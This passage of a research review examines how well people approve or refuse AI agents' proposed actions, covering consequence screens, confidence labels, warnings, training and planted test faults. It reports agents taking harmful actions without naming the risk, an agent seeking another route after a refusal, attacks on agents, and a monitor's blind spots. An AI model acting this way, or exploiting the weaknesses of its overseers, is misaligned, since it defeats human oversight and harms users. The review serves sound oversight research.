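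The improvement in judgement is also less certain. Even if every decision were independent, chance alone would produce a difference in d′ this large about 6% of the time. It would almost never produce a difference in the criterion as large as the one observed.

Refusing more readily improved results in this experiment because half the proposals were bad, but it might not be worthwhile where bad proposals are rare. If people behaved the same way when one proposal in a thousand was bad, those with the consequence screen would stop about three more bad proposals per 10,000 reviewed than those with the plain prompt. They would also refuse about 580 more good ones and, at the median decision times, take 47 more hours in total.

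### Arranging the facts

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The full log and the consequence screen contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so arrangement may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

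The consequence screen did not reduce approvals of proposals whose violations depended on several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with either display. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The Brier score improved mostly because people made better decisions. If people had always given their group's actual accuracy as their confidence, they would have scored 0.216 with the plain prompt and 0.155 with the consequence screen. That improvement is nearly as large as the observed one, so people showed little sign of getting better at recognizing which of their decisions were wrong. The averages also don't show whether people felt surer about the bad proposals they still approved, as they did with the clearer record that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

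Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but a real system would sometimes get them wrong. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor, a program that traces where a file's contents came from and compares the planned action with the user's restriction. It flagged 107 of 120 bad proposals, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. If approvers refused 76% of the flagged bad proposals, the refusal rate in the experiment, and accepted all the others, they would stop about 68% of bad proposals, the same share as people who read the full log.

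The monitor also did better than the people, though on different cases. It wrongly flagged five of 120 good proposals, while people with the consequence screen wrongly refused 17 of 120. As Bainbridge's argument implies, a program that can describe a danger accurately can often prevent it. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions without asking anyone, successful attacks on two small AI agents fell from 110 to 13 in 240 runs, while the number of legitimate tasks the agents completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240.

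People may be more useful where the monitor lacks evidence, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them those cases with the missing evidence clearly marked. Blocking all such cases instead cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77% when parts of the agent's record were missing.

### The machine's stated confidence

A simpler way to communicate risk is to display the machine's confidence. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them deal with ice. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence. The pilots who received updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working, and estimated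 the aid's accuracy more precisely.

McGuirl and Sarter argue that an overall reliability figure doesn't help a pilot decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. But the pilots in their study used the confidence updates crudely. Many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including correct advice, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

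Stated confidence improves decisions only if people have a better alternative when the machine is unsure. The pilots could watch how the aircraft responded and change course. The 72 participants in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's (2020) experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had no such alternative. They guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to submit their own answer or an AI's. Some also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

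People who saw the AI's confidence figures appropriately relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the figures. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. They were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, because the cases where it was often wrong were also hard for them. A low confidence figure therefore gave them a reason to doubt the AI's answer but didn't help them find a better one.

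In an experiment closer to the approval level, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students send uncrewed vehicles on missions, either accepting the plan an aid recommended or choosing the alternative. The aid was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether its confidence was rated "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters had explained that these ratings meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, which matched the aid's true success rates.

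The two groups performed almost identically. Students refused 72% of wrong plans with the confidence labels and 73% without them, and d′ was about 2 in both groups. The labels did change which wrong plans students caught. They refused 74% of wrong plans when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident.

That pattern is consistent with good use of the labels. To be right as often as possible, someone with a d′ of 2 should refuse about 79% of wrong plans at the lower confidence and only 46% at the higher. Even perfect use of the labels would have raised the share of correct decisions only from about 87% to 89%, so the experiment could not have shown a large benefit. But it does reveal a risk of confidence labels, because the better approvers use them, the more likely they are to accept the errors about which the machine is most confident.

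This is a bigger problem with language models, which often overstate their confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people an older model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the most uncertain words.

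None of the displays made people more accurate. People accepted 47% of wrong answers without uncertainty information and between 51% and 58% with it, though those differences could be due to chance. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often overall. Step-by-step scores made people check less, and they opened the linked sources for about 32% of questions instead of 56%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

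The step-by-step scores made people less sure of their own answers, with average confidence falling from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. Since they were right only about 65% of the time, their confidence probably became better calibrated. Their decisions didn't improve, though, and lower confidence doesn't make approvers safer if they also check less.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, a 2025 paper that reviews earlier experiments, describes one in which people did better when an AI overstated its confidence. This can happen if the AI is more accurate than they are and they don't follow its advice often enough. For an approver who has to catch rare but dangerous actions, overstated confidence would remove a reason to check.

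### The risks of each option

An approver can learn from a machine's stated confidence how likely it is to be wrong, but not what would happen if it were wrong or if they refused the action.

Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, tested showing people a numerical risk for each option. They had 324 students judge whether flight routes would come within 20 nautical miles of a dangerous storm in the next 45 minutes. Sometimes the students judged one route, and sometimes they compared two. One group saw only radar images. The other groups also saw the probability of meeting the storm on each route, for example 89% on one and 29% on the other. The researchers simulated these probabilities at three levels of accuracy.

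| Information | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | None | 0.24 |
| Radar and risks as accurate as forecasts at the time | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Radar and more accurate risks | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Radar and highly accurate risks | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Accurate risk figures helped students a good deal, but figures of the quality available at the time helped only slightly. Students in every group that saw the figures would have scored better if they had adopted them as their own judgement. An organisation can't assume that approvers will make full use of a good risk estimate.

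The students did better when they compared two routes than when they judged one, especially when the figures were more accurate. But this isn't evidence that showing the risks of both options helps, because one route in each pair was always safe and the other always dangerous. A student who recognised either route therefore also knew about the other. A proper test would show some students the risk of both routes in a pair and others the risk of only one.

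Approvers also need to know how bad each outcome would be. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched simulated buildings while a robot advised them to wear light or heavy armour. All participants knew that a search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but that if they wore light armour and there were gunmen inside, an injury would add 20 seconds.

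Half the buildings contained gunmen and the robot was right 70% of the time, so when it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following that advice took 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 for refusing it. Someone with no other evidence should therefore have refused every recommendation of light armour. The participants couldn't work this out because choosing well requires knowing both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, and the researchers hadn't told them how often the robot was wrong.

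Tatasciore and colleagues came closer to showing the consequences of every option. One version of their display gave the aid's estimates of travel time, fuel use and risk of detection for both the recommended plan and the alternative. It also showed how the aid had reached those estimates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing the plans from the effect of seeing the aid's reasoning.

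Hossain's consequence screen described only what approval would do. It did not state how likely or serious any harm would be, or the downsides of refusing. None of these trials compares a prompt that describes the risks of approving with one that also describes the risks of refusing. The evidence is therefore much more direct for showing approvers the consequences of an action than for showing them the risks of each option.

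Telling approvers what could happen if they refuse would probably make them refuse less often. They might then approve some of the good proposals that approvers rejected with the consequence screen, but they might also approve some unsafe ones. Refusing can be dangerous, as it was for the Patriot crews who thought a missile was approaching. An AI agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another route, as happened to one of the programmers Salerno and colleagues interviewed.

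Researchers disagree about how best to express a probability. Zhang and colleagues used figures such as "8 times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understood frequencies better than probabilities. Parmar and Thomas used percentages because people in studies of wind forecasts had made better decisions with "90% chance" than with "9 out of 10". Words alone can be vaguer than either kind of figure. Parmar and Thomas give the example of a weather system that labelled some storms "possibly hazardous", leaving pilots to decide what that meant.

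Small risks also accumulate, and people tend to underestimate how much. If each of 200 approvals independently has a 0.1% chance of causing damage, there is about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) that at least one will. An approver who reads "0.1%" on every prompt may never think about the risk of the whole session.

### Explanations

Explanations can help approvers find an AI's mistakes, but can also make them more likely to accept those mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an AI's answer much easier to check. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People's accuracy still improved, because the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

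Zhang and colleagues also tested their own explanation, a chart showing how much each fact about a person contributed to the AI's prediction. It had no visible effect on when people trusted the AI, but only nine people saw it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident as they saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, but the explanation didn't make them more accurate than the answer alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research suggesting that explanations are most useful when they show where and why an AI might fail.

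The detailed display in Tatasciore's experiment revealed the aid's mistakes. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. Students still refused only 73% of wrong plans with this display, compared with 72% without it. They accepted 91% of correct plans with the display, compared with 86% without it. Sensitivity therefore increased from 1.81 to 2.15, but students also became more inclined to agree with the aid.

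Students had to compare the chart with the map to notice the missing symbol. They may not have done so carefully, since they made correct decisions about a second faster with the detailed display. For an approver whose main job is to stop bad actions, this kind of transparency would save time and prevent some wrongful refusals, but it would not improve safety.

A broader review, the psychologist Chris Wickens's presentation *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, is more favourable. It summarises 15 studies of transparency, which covers measures such as stated confidence, explanations, access to raw data and teaching people in advance how a system can fail. Twelve of the studies found that transparency reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found that it increased the harm.

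The count is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the benefits were, and studies that find a benefit may be more likely to be published. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a contrary experiment by Bhaskara and others, in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice.

Wickens advises designers to keep displays simple so that they don't distract people or add to their workload. In the armour experiment, Akash and colleagues found that the most detailed reports, which included thermal images of the building, were usually the most likely to make people stop trusting the robot. That was often an improvement, given the robot's error rate. But those reports were also the most likely to keep people's workload high, which could be a problem for someone who has to answer dozens of requests.

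### Frequent warnings and false alarms

A common objection to risk warnings is that people soon ignore them. Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to browser warnings about insecure connections, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time.

The best-known field study, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), found more variation in how people respond to warnings. It covered more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, so the design of the warnings may not explain the whole gap. Users continued past a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites.

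Repeating a warning reduces the attention people pay to it. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. The scans measured visual processing, not whether people made safer decisions, so they support varying a warning's appearance but don't prove that this prevents mistakes.

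People can also read a warning, believe it and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A label identifying it as AI had no effect. Labels that described the flattery and its possible harms changed what people thought of the chatbot but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One suggested reason is that people accept that others are influenced this way but doubt that they are themselves. The study concerned personal advice, but a general notice that an agent "may make mistakes" could fail for the same reason.

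Warning only about suspicious proposals would reduce repetition, but most warnings would still be false if bad proposals were rare. Hossain's monitor flagged 89% of bad proposals and about 4% of good ones. With ten bad proposals in 10,000, it would raise about nine true alarms and 416 false ones. An approver who saw nearly 50 false alarms for every true one might well stop paying attention.

Approvers would be wrong to stop checking flagged proposals, at least on the figures used earlier. About 2% of flagged proposals would be bad, compared with 0.1% of all proposals, so a $1 check of a flagged proposal would be worth about $8. Approvers are more likely to keep checking if they know that most alarms are false and why each one is still worth checking.

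The monitor also performed worse without information about what the user had forbidden, detecting 38% of violations that depended on earlier steps instead of 86% and raising three times as many false alarms. Warning about every sensitive action is therefore a poor substitute for warning based on the user's restrictions.

### Wrong warnings, and agents that don't give any

A wrong risk label can be worse than no label. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots did worse with wrong information than with no aid, especially when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Approvers also most need help with unfamiliar cases, and a labelling program that works well on routine proposals may fail on them.

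The agent proposing an action is an especially doubtful source of warnings about it. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks in which a fact such as someone's pregnancy made an action harmful. In one set of tests, the eight agent versions took the harmful action in 18% to 94% of runs. In at least 83% of those harmful runs, the agent named no risk in either its reply or its final message.

The agents did less harm when the user had already mentioned the risk and asked for the action anyway, but they still failed to name a risk in roughly three-quarters or more of the harmful runs. An agent explicitly told to list the dangers of each action might do better. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may describe the risks of the wrong task, and one following an attacker's instructions may leave the risks out.

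Hossain and colleagues record the agent's actions and the files it uses instead of asking it to describe its own work. This is safer, though it depends on the record being complete. They also link each consequence statement to the events it is based on, so that approvers can check it. Nobody has yet tested whether approvers would catch a false statement by following those links, and Hossain and colleagues call this a necessary next experiment.

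### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Another approach is to have people make their own decision before they see the machine's. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this on 130 people with two well-known puzzles that tempt people into wrong answers. People without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who could first answer alone and then consult it got 67%. The last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions.

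However, ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment showed that an initial attempt led people to make better use of good advice, but it didn't test whether this protects them from bad advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose how to respond to teaching scenarios. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat a misleading one. Those who saw the misleading recommendation first did worse than people who had no AI. The order mattered mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when a safeguard against unsafe approvals should make a difference.

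*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal verdicts. People who had not yet seen an incorrect AI assessment gave verdicts closer to what the testimony indicated than people who had seen one. This shows that wrong assessments distort judgement, but people who decide first may still change their decision after seeing one. Rosbach's pathologists made their own estimates first and still gave up some correct ones for wrong advice.

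Deciding before seeing the machine's proposal also takes a lot of effort, because the person has to do much of the work the machine was supposed to save. This approach suits a doctor reading a scan better than a programmer approving a command, because the programmer would have to work out the right command before seeing the agent's. An approver can more easily decide in advance which outcomes are acceptable, as the user did by allowing the auditor only summary totals.

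General rules set in advance did little to protect Yan's participants. Hossain's full log and consequence screen showed approvers the user's original restriction as they decided, which may work better. But the full log introduced the restriction and the agent's history together, so the experiment can't show how much the restriction contributed. Adding only the restriction to a detailed prompt would be an easy way to find out.

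## Trials of training approvers

Training is the other common remedy. An employer can warn approvers that the machine makes mistakes, teach them how and where it makes them, let them encounter its mistakes during practice, or repeat any of these at intervals. Researchers have mostly tested warnings and practice, usually on students and within hours of the training.

### Telling people that the machine errs

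People can know that a machine is fallible and still follow it. In the first of Skitka's studies for NASA, students estimated that about 82% of an automated aid's directives were right, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The aid was actually right 94% of the time, so telling them its real error rate would have reassured them.

In 2000, Skitka published a second study, with Mosier and Burdick, that tested whether better instructions would help. The 144 students flew the same simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Each received one of three instructions about checking, and the aid gave six wrong directives during the session.

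| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
| People over-rely on such aids in two ways; here is how to avoid it, and you must check every directive | 2.59 (43%) |

The longest instruction explained errors of omission and commission. Students who heard it followed a third fewer wrong directives than those told only that they could check the directives, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

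The results don't establish Skitka's conclusion that an order to check does nothing by itself. Students who got only the order did slightly better than the first group and slightly worse than the third. If each instruction went to 32 crews, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the order and the full explanation about one time in seven. So the order may have helped a little, and the explanation may have added less than it seems to.

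Skitka doesn't report whether the students who heard the explanation also ignored more of the aid's correct directives. They may have become better at spotting wrong directives (a higher d′), or just more reluctant to follow any directive (a lower criterion).

The word "Verify" appeared with every directive for half the students, but it made no difference. Habituation theory predicts this for a message that never changes.

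Working in pairs didn't help either. On average, crews followed 54% of the wrong directives. If a student working alone follows 54%, two students checking independently would both accept only 29%. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and each student may have relied on the other to check. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches could fail in the same way.

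*Check the box!* (2023) tested a warning in recruitment. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants had good ratings but lacked an essential requirement, and one had a poor rating because the software hadn't recognised an academic title.

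A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The people who read about errors checked more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent an average of 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. But they didn't choose better, picking an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since even the control group was nearly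 always right.

They also rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72, although the decisions were no better. The warning seems to have made them overconfident. But two of the four questions behind that rating asked how thoroughly they had checked, so the higher rating may partly be an accurate report of extra checking.

Reminding people of their responsibility made them feel more responsible but had no detectable effect on their checking or their choices. *Check the box!* cites an earlier flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. The paper suggests that people may improve when they have to answer for how they decide, but not for the outcome. Participants may also expect the researchers to judge them regardless of the instructions.

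A warning about what a machine may have been instructed to do can have a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that developers or users can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Their views changed 48% less than those of people who hadn't read it (95% interval 37% to 60%).

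That effect is much stronger than the effect of the labels on flattering chatbots, but it doesn't transfer easily to approvers. Orchinik and Rand measured how far people's views moved but not whether the chatbot's arguments were sound, so a warning that made people resist good and bad arguments equally would have produced the same result. An approver who reacted that way would refuse more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

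### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of people with much more preparation than a short warning provides. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

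Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The others received unaltered recommendations.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

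These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's first-choice diagnoses were correct about 62% of the time on the three cases with wrong advice, compared with 90.5% in the first group. Some participants also never saw the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

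The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of teaching. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may come from good advice raising the first group's scores, rather than from errors lowering the second group's.

To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign the course itself at random. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model being trained. They reported higher AI literacy than the 133 people in a control group, scoring 55.2 compared with 51.4. But what people say they know is a poor guide to how they will decide. In Fernandes's experiment, people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

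Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people trusted an aid more after learning why it might err. A course for approvers could have the same effect if it explains why an agent makes errors but never gives trainees a chance to miss one.

### Meeting the machine's mistakes

Flight and process-control researchers have tried letting trainees experience failures directly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on a simulated spacecraft life-support system like the one in the later Berlin experiments. When a fault occurred, an aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, which the student carried out.

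The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students after each practice session how many faults they had detected.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid was right about the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The results cover 23 students and exclude one who hadn't followed the procedure.

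| | Told that the aid could fail | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Students who had practiced with missed alarms did much better the first time the alarm failed. The other students had caught up by the second failure, because they had now experienced one too. They apparently learned as much from one failure on the job as the trained students had from two in practice. Training lets people learn without anyone getting hurt, which matters most where the first real failure could be a disaster.

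But the students learned only about the kind of failure they had encountered. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely between faults, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no sign that they became more wary of the aid in general.

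An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found the reverse. Trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. The later paper describes this result and concludes that training should include failures of each of a system's main functions.

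Of the two experiments, the one on wrong diagnoses is closer to approval work, because a wrong diagnosis, like a bad proposal, does harm only if someone accepts it. However, it gives better evidence about checking than about errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, which is about five people across both groups, too few to tell whether the training prevented errors.

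*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, gives more detail on the larger Berlin experiment described earlier. Students who had seen the aid fail at the very start of the session accepted a later wrong diagnosis less often. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

Failure exposure appears most effective soon afterwards:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
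|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit came from the students who worked for half an hour. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, especially since part of the change comes from fewer errors among the students who hadn't encountered a failure.

Checking didn't fade over the same two hours. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap persisted. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure, then partly recovered over the next ten or so correct diagnoses. They seem to have kept the habit of checking even as they regained some trust.

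### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Yet in Skitka's study, published ten years earlier, students followed fewer wrong directives after an explanation of the errors people make. Manzey had also helped run the early Berlin training experiments, so ignorance of the evidence doesn't explain the review's conclusions.

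The two claims are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong directives. The review also counts errors of omission as automation bias, and none of Skitka's instructions reduced those. Much of the bias remains after training, which matters when deciding whether to rely on human approval. Anyone deciding whether to pay for training also needs to know how much it reduces the bias.

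The studies also measure different outcomes. In *Check the box!*, people checked more but did not make better choices. In the Berlin experiments, some students opened every relevant reading and still approved the wrong diagnosis. A training course could therefore increase checking without reducing unsafe approvals, and only a reduction in unsafe approvals would directly show that approvers protect people.

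How much a reduction is worth depends on the stakes. Suppose approvers see 10,000 proposals, ten of them bad, and training has the same effect on them as Skitka's explanation had on the students. They would stop about two more bad proposals. If each bad proposal would cost $500, the training saves about $1,000, but checking every proposal as instructed, at $1 per check, could cost up to $10,000. If each bad proposal would cost $50,000, the training saves about $100,000, far more than the checks cost.

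Training people to check everything is therefore poorly suited to routine, low-stakes approvals. Approvers would probably stop checking everything anyway, for the reasons in the cost-of-checking theory. Teaching them which few proposals to check would be more useful, but none of these trials tested that.

### Repeating the training

Many organisations repeat safety training every year, but no published trial seems to have tested refresher training for people who approve a machine's proposals. *Check the box!* recommends regular reminders that the system can fail, as well as deliberate errors that the system points out when users overlook them, but it tested neither.

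The closest large body of evidence is on phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent emails to get people to click a link or give away a password. Like approvers, employees who deal with email make quick decisions about a long series of mostly harmless requests, including a few bad ones that look normal. But employees can often ignore an email with little harm, while an approver who ignores a proposal holds up the work. Phishing emails are also deliberately deceptive, which is true of only some bad proposals.

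Grant Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomised trial of ten simulated phishing campaigns with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Employees in the training groups who fell for a simulated email saw teaching material straight away. On average, trained employees fell for the simulated emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Most people spent very little time on the material.

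Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the organisation's compulsory annual course and how well they did. If the course worked for a while and then wore off, those who had taken it recently should have done better. The timing of the course wasn't random, so this is weaker evidence than the trial, but it suggests that more frequent courses of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

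Training can do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after falling for a simulated phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the page made them feel that the company was protecting them. Approvers might similarly become less careful after learning that security staff are testing the system.

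A smaller German study had more encouraging results on what people remember. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (2020), Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues taught staff at a public agency to tell phishing emails from genuine ones. The staff were still better at it after four months, but no longer clearly better after six. Reminders then restored their performance, and short videos and interactive examples worked best.

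The German researchers tested whether people could recognise phishing when asked to look for it, while Ho and Lain recorded what people did during a working day, when they weren't expecting a test. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict, because people can keep a skill for months and seldom use it. If the same is true of approvers, a refresher course every few months could maintain their ability to recognise a bad proposal without making them look for one.

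The evidence on approvers covers much shorter periods. In Berlin, the extra checking lasted at least two hours. In Dissanayake's experiment with programmers, the benefit of a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task. None of these trials followed trained approvers for weeks or months, so an employer who trains approvers annually, perhaps to meet the AI Act's requirements, has no direct evidence that a year is the right interval.

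### Planting faults among real cases

Airports can test screeners without warning while they work, using a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. A company could do the same with permission prompts by inserting harmless fakes that look dangerous, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests for testing reviewers.

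Planted cases can improve performance by teaching people what a threat looks like, which raises d′. They can also improve it by making threats seem more common, which lowers the criterion, so people report a threat on weaker evidence.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) studied the second effect in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Volunteers searched images for targets, including images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. They missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. They had become less willing to report a target, although their ability to tell images with targets from images without them hadn't changed.

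Several attempts to correct this failed, but a series of short retraining periods worked. During these periods, targets were common and the volunteers learned at once whether each answer was right. Afterwards, when targets were rare and they got no feedback, they kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present. This is the most promising evidence for frequent refresher training, although the volunteers were looking for objects in pictures, not judging a machine's proposals.

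People can also learn from planted cases. Saskia Koller and colleagues (2008) found that airport screeners became better at detecting prohibited items after months of regular practice with a computer program that adapted to each person. Screeners have to learn what a dismantled weapon looks like on an X-ray, including from unusual angles. People who approve AI agents' actions may have as much to learn about what a harmful command looks like, provided the prompt shows enough to identify it.

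The difference matters because making faults seem more common can lead approvers to refuse more good proposals. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal costs $20 and an unsafe approval costs $500, and the approver should refuse only 20% of bad proposals when one in a thousand is bad. Suppose the company plants about 90 faults among 10,000 real proposals, so that about one in a hundred appears to be bad. An approver who adjusts to that rate will refuse 62% of bad proposals and nearly 5% of good ones.

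Among the 10,000 real proposals, the approver now stops about four more of the ten bad ones, which saves about $2,100. They also wrongly refuse about 430 more good ones, which costs about $8,700. Planting faults made this approver's decisions worse because they were already responding correctly to the true rate of bad proposals. It would pay only if an unsafe approval cost more than about $2,000, though it could also help an approver who had stopped reading the prompts.

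If planted faults work by teaching approvers, they need not cause more wrongful refusals. Approvers also wouldn't need to believe that faults are common, so the company could tell them which cases were tests and how rare real faults are.

Planted faults may also change approvers' incentives. Approvers and their managers may hear within seconds about a missed planted fault, whereas an approver may never hear about a missed real one. Employees who face few consequences for a real mistake may therefore have a stronger reason to catch a planted one. If so, the improvement could disappear when the tests stop, even if the approvers still know how to recognise a fault.

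Researchers could find out which effect is at work by giving two groups of approvers the same planted faults and explaining the missed ones to only one group. Both groups would have the same reason to think faults are common, so a higher d′ in the group that got explanations would have to come from teaching. A third group, with no planted faults, would show how much the others' criterion had moved. All three groups would also need to judge good proposals, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

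The test should include kinds of faults that were not planted in the training. Bahner's students learned to watch for the failure they had met but were no better at catching the other kind, and people who practise on planted faults may have the same weakness. For example, an approver who has seen dozens of fake commands to delete a database may be very good at refusing the next one but still approve sending an auditor a file of raw invoice rows.
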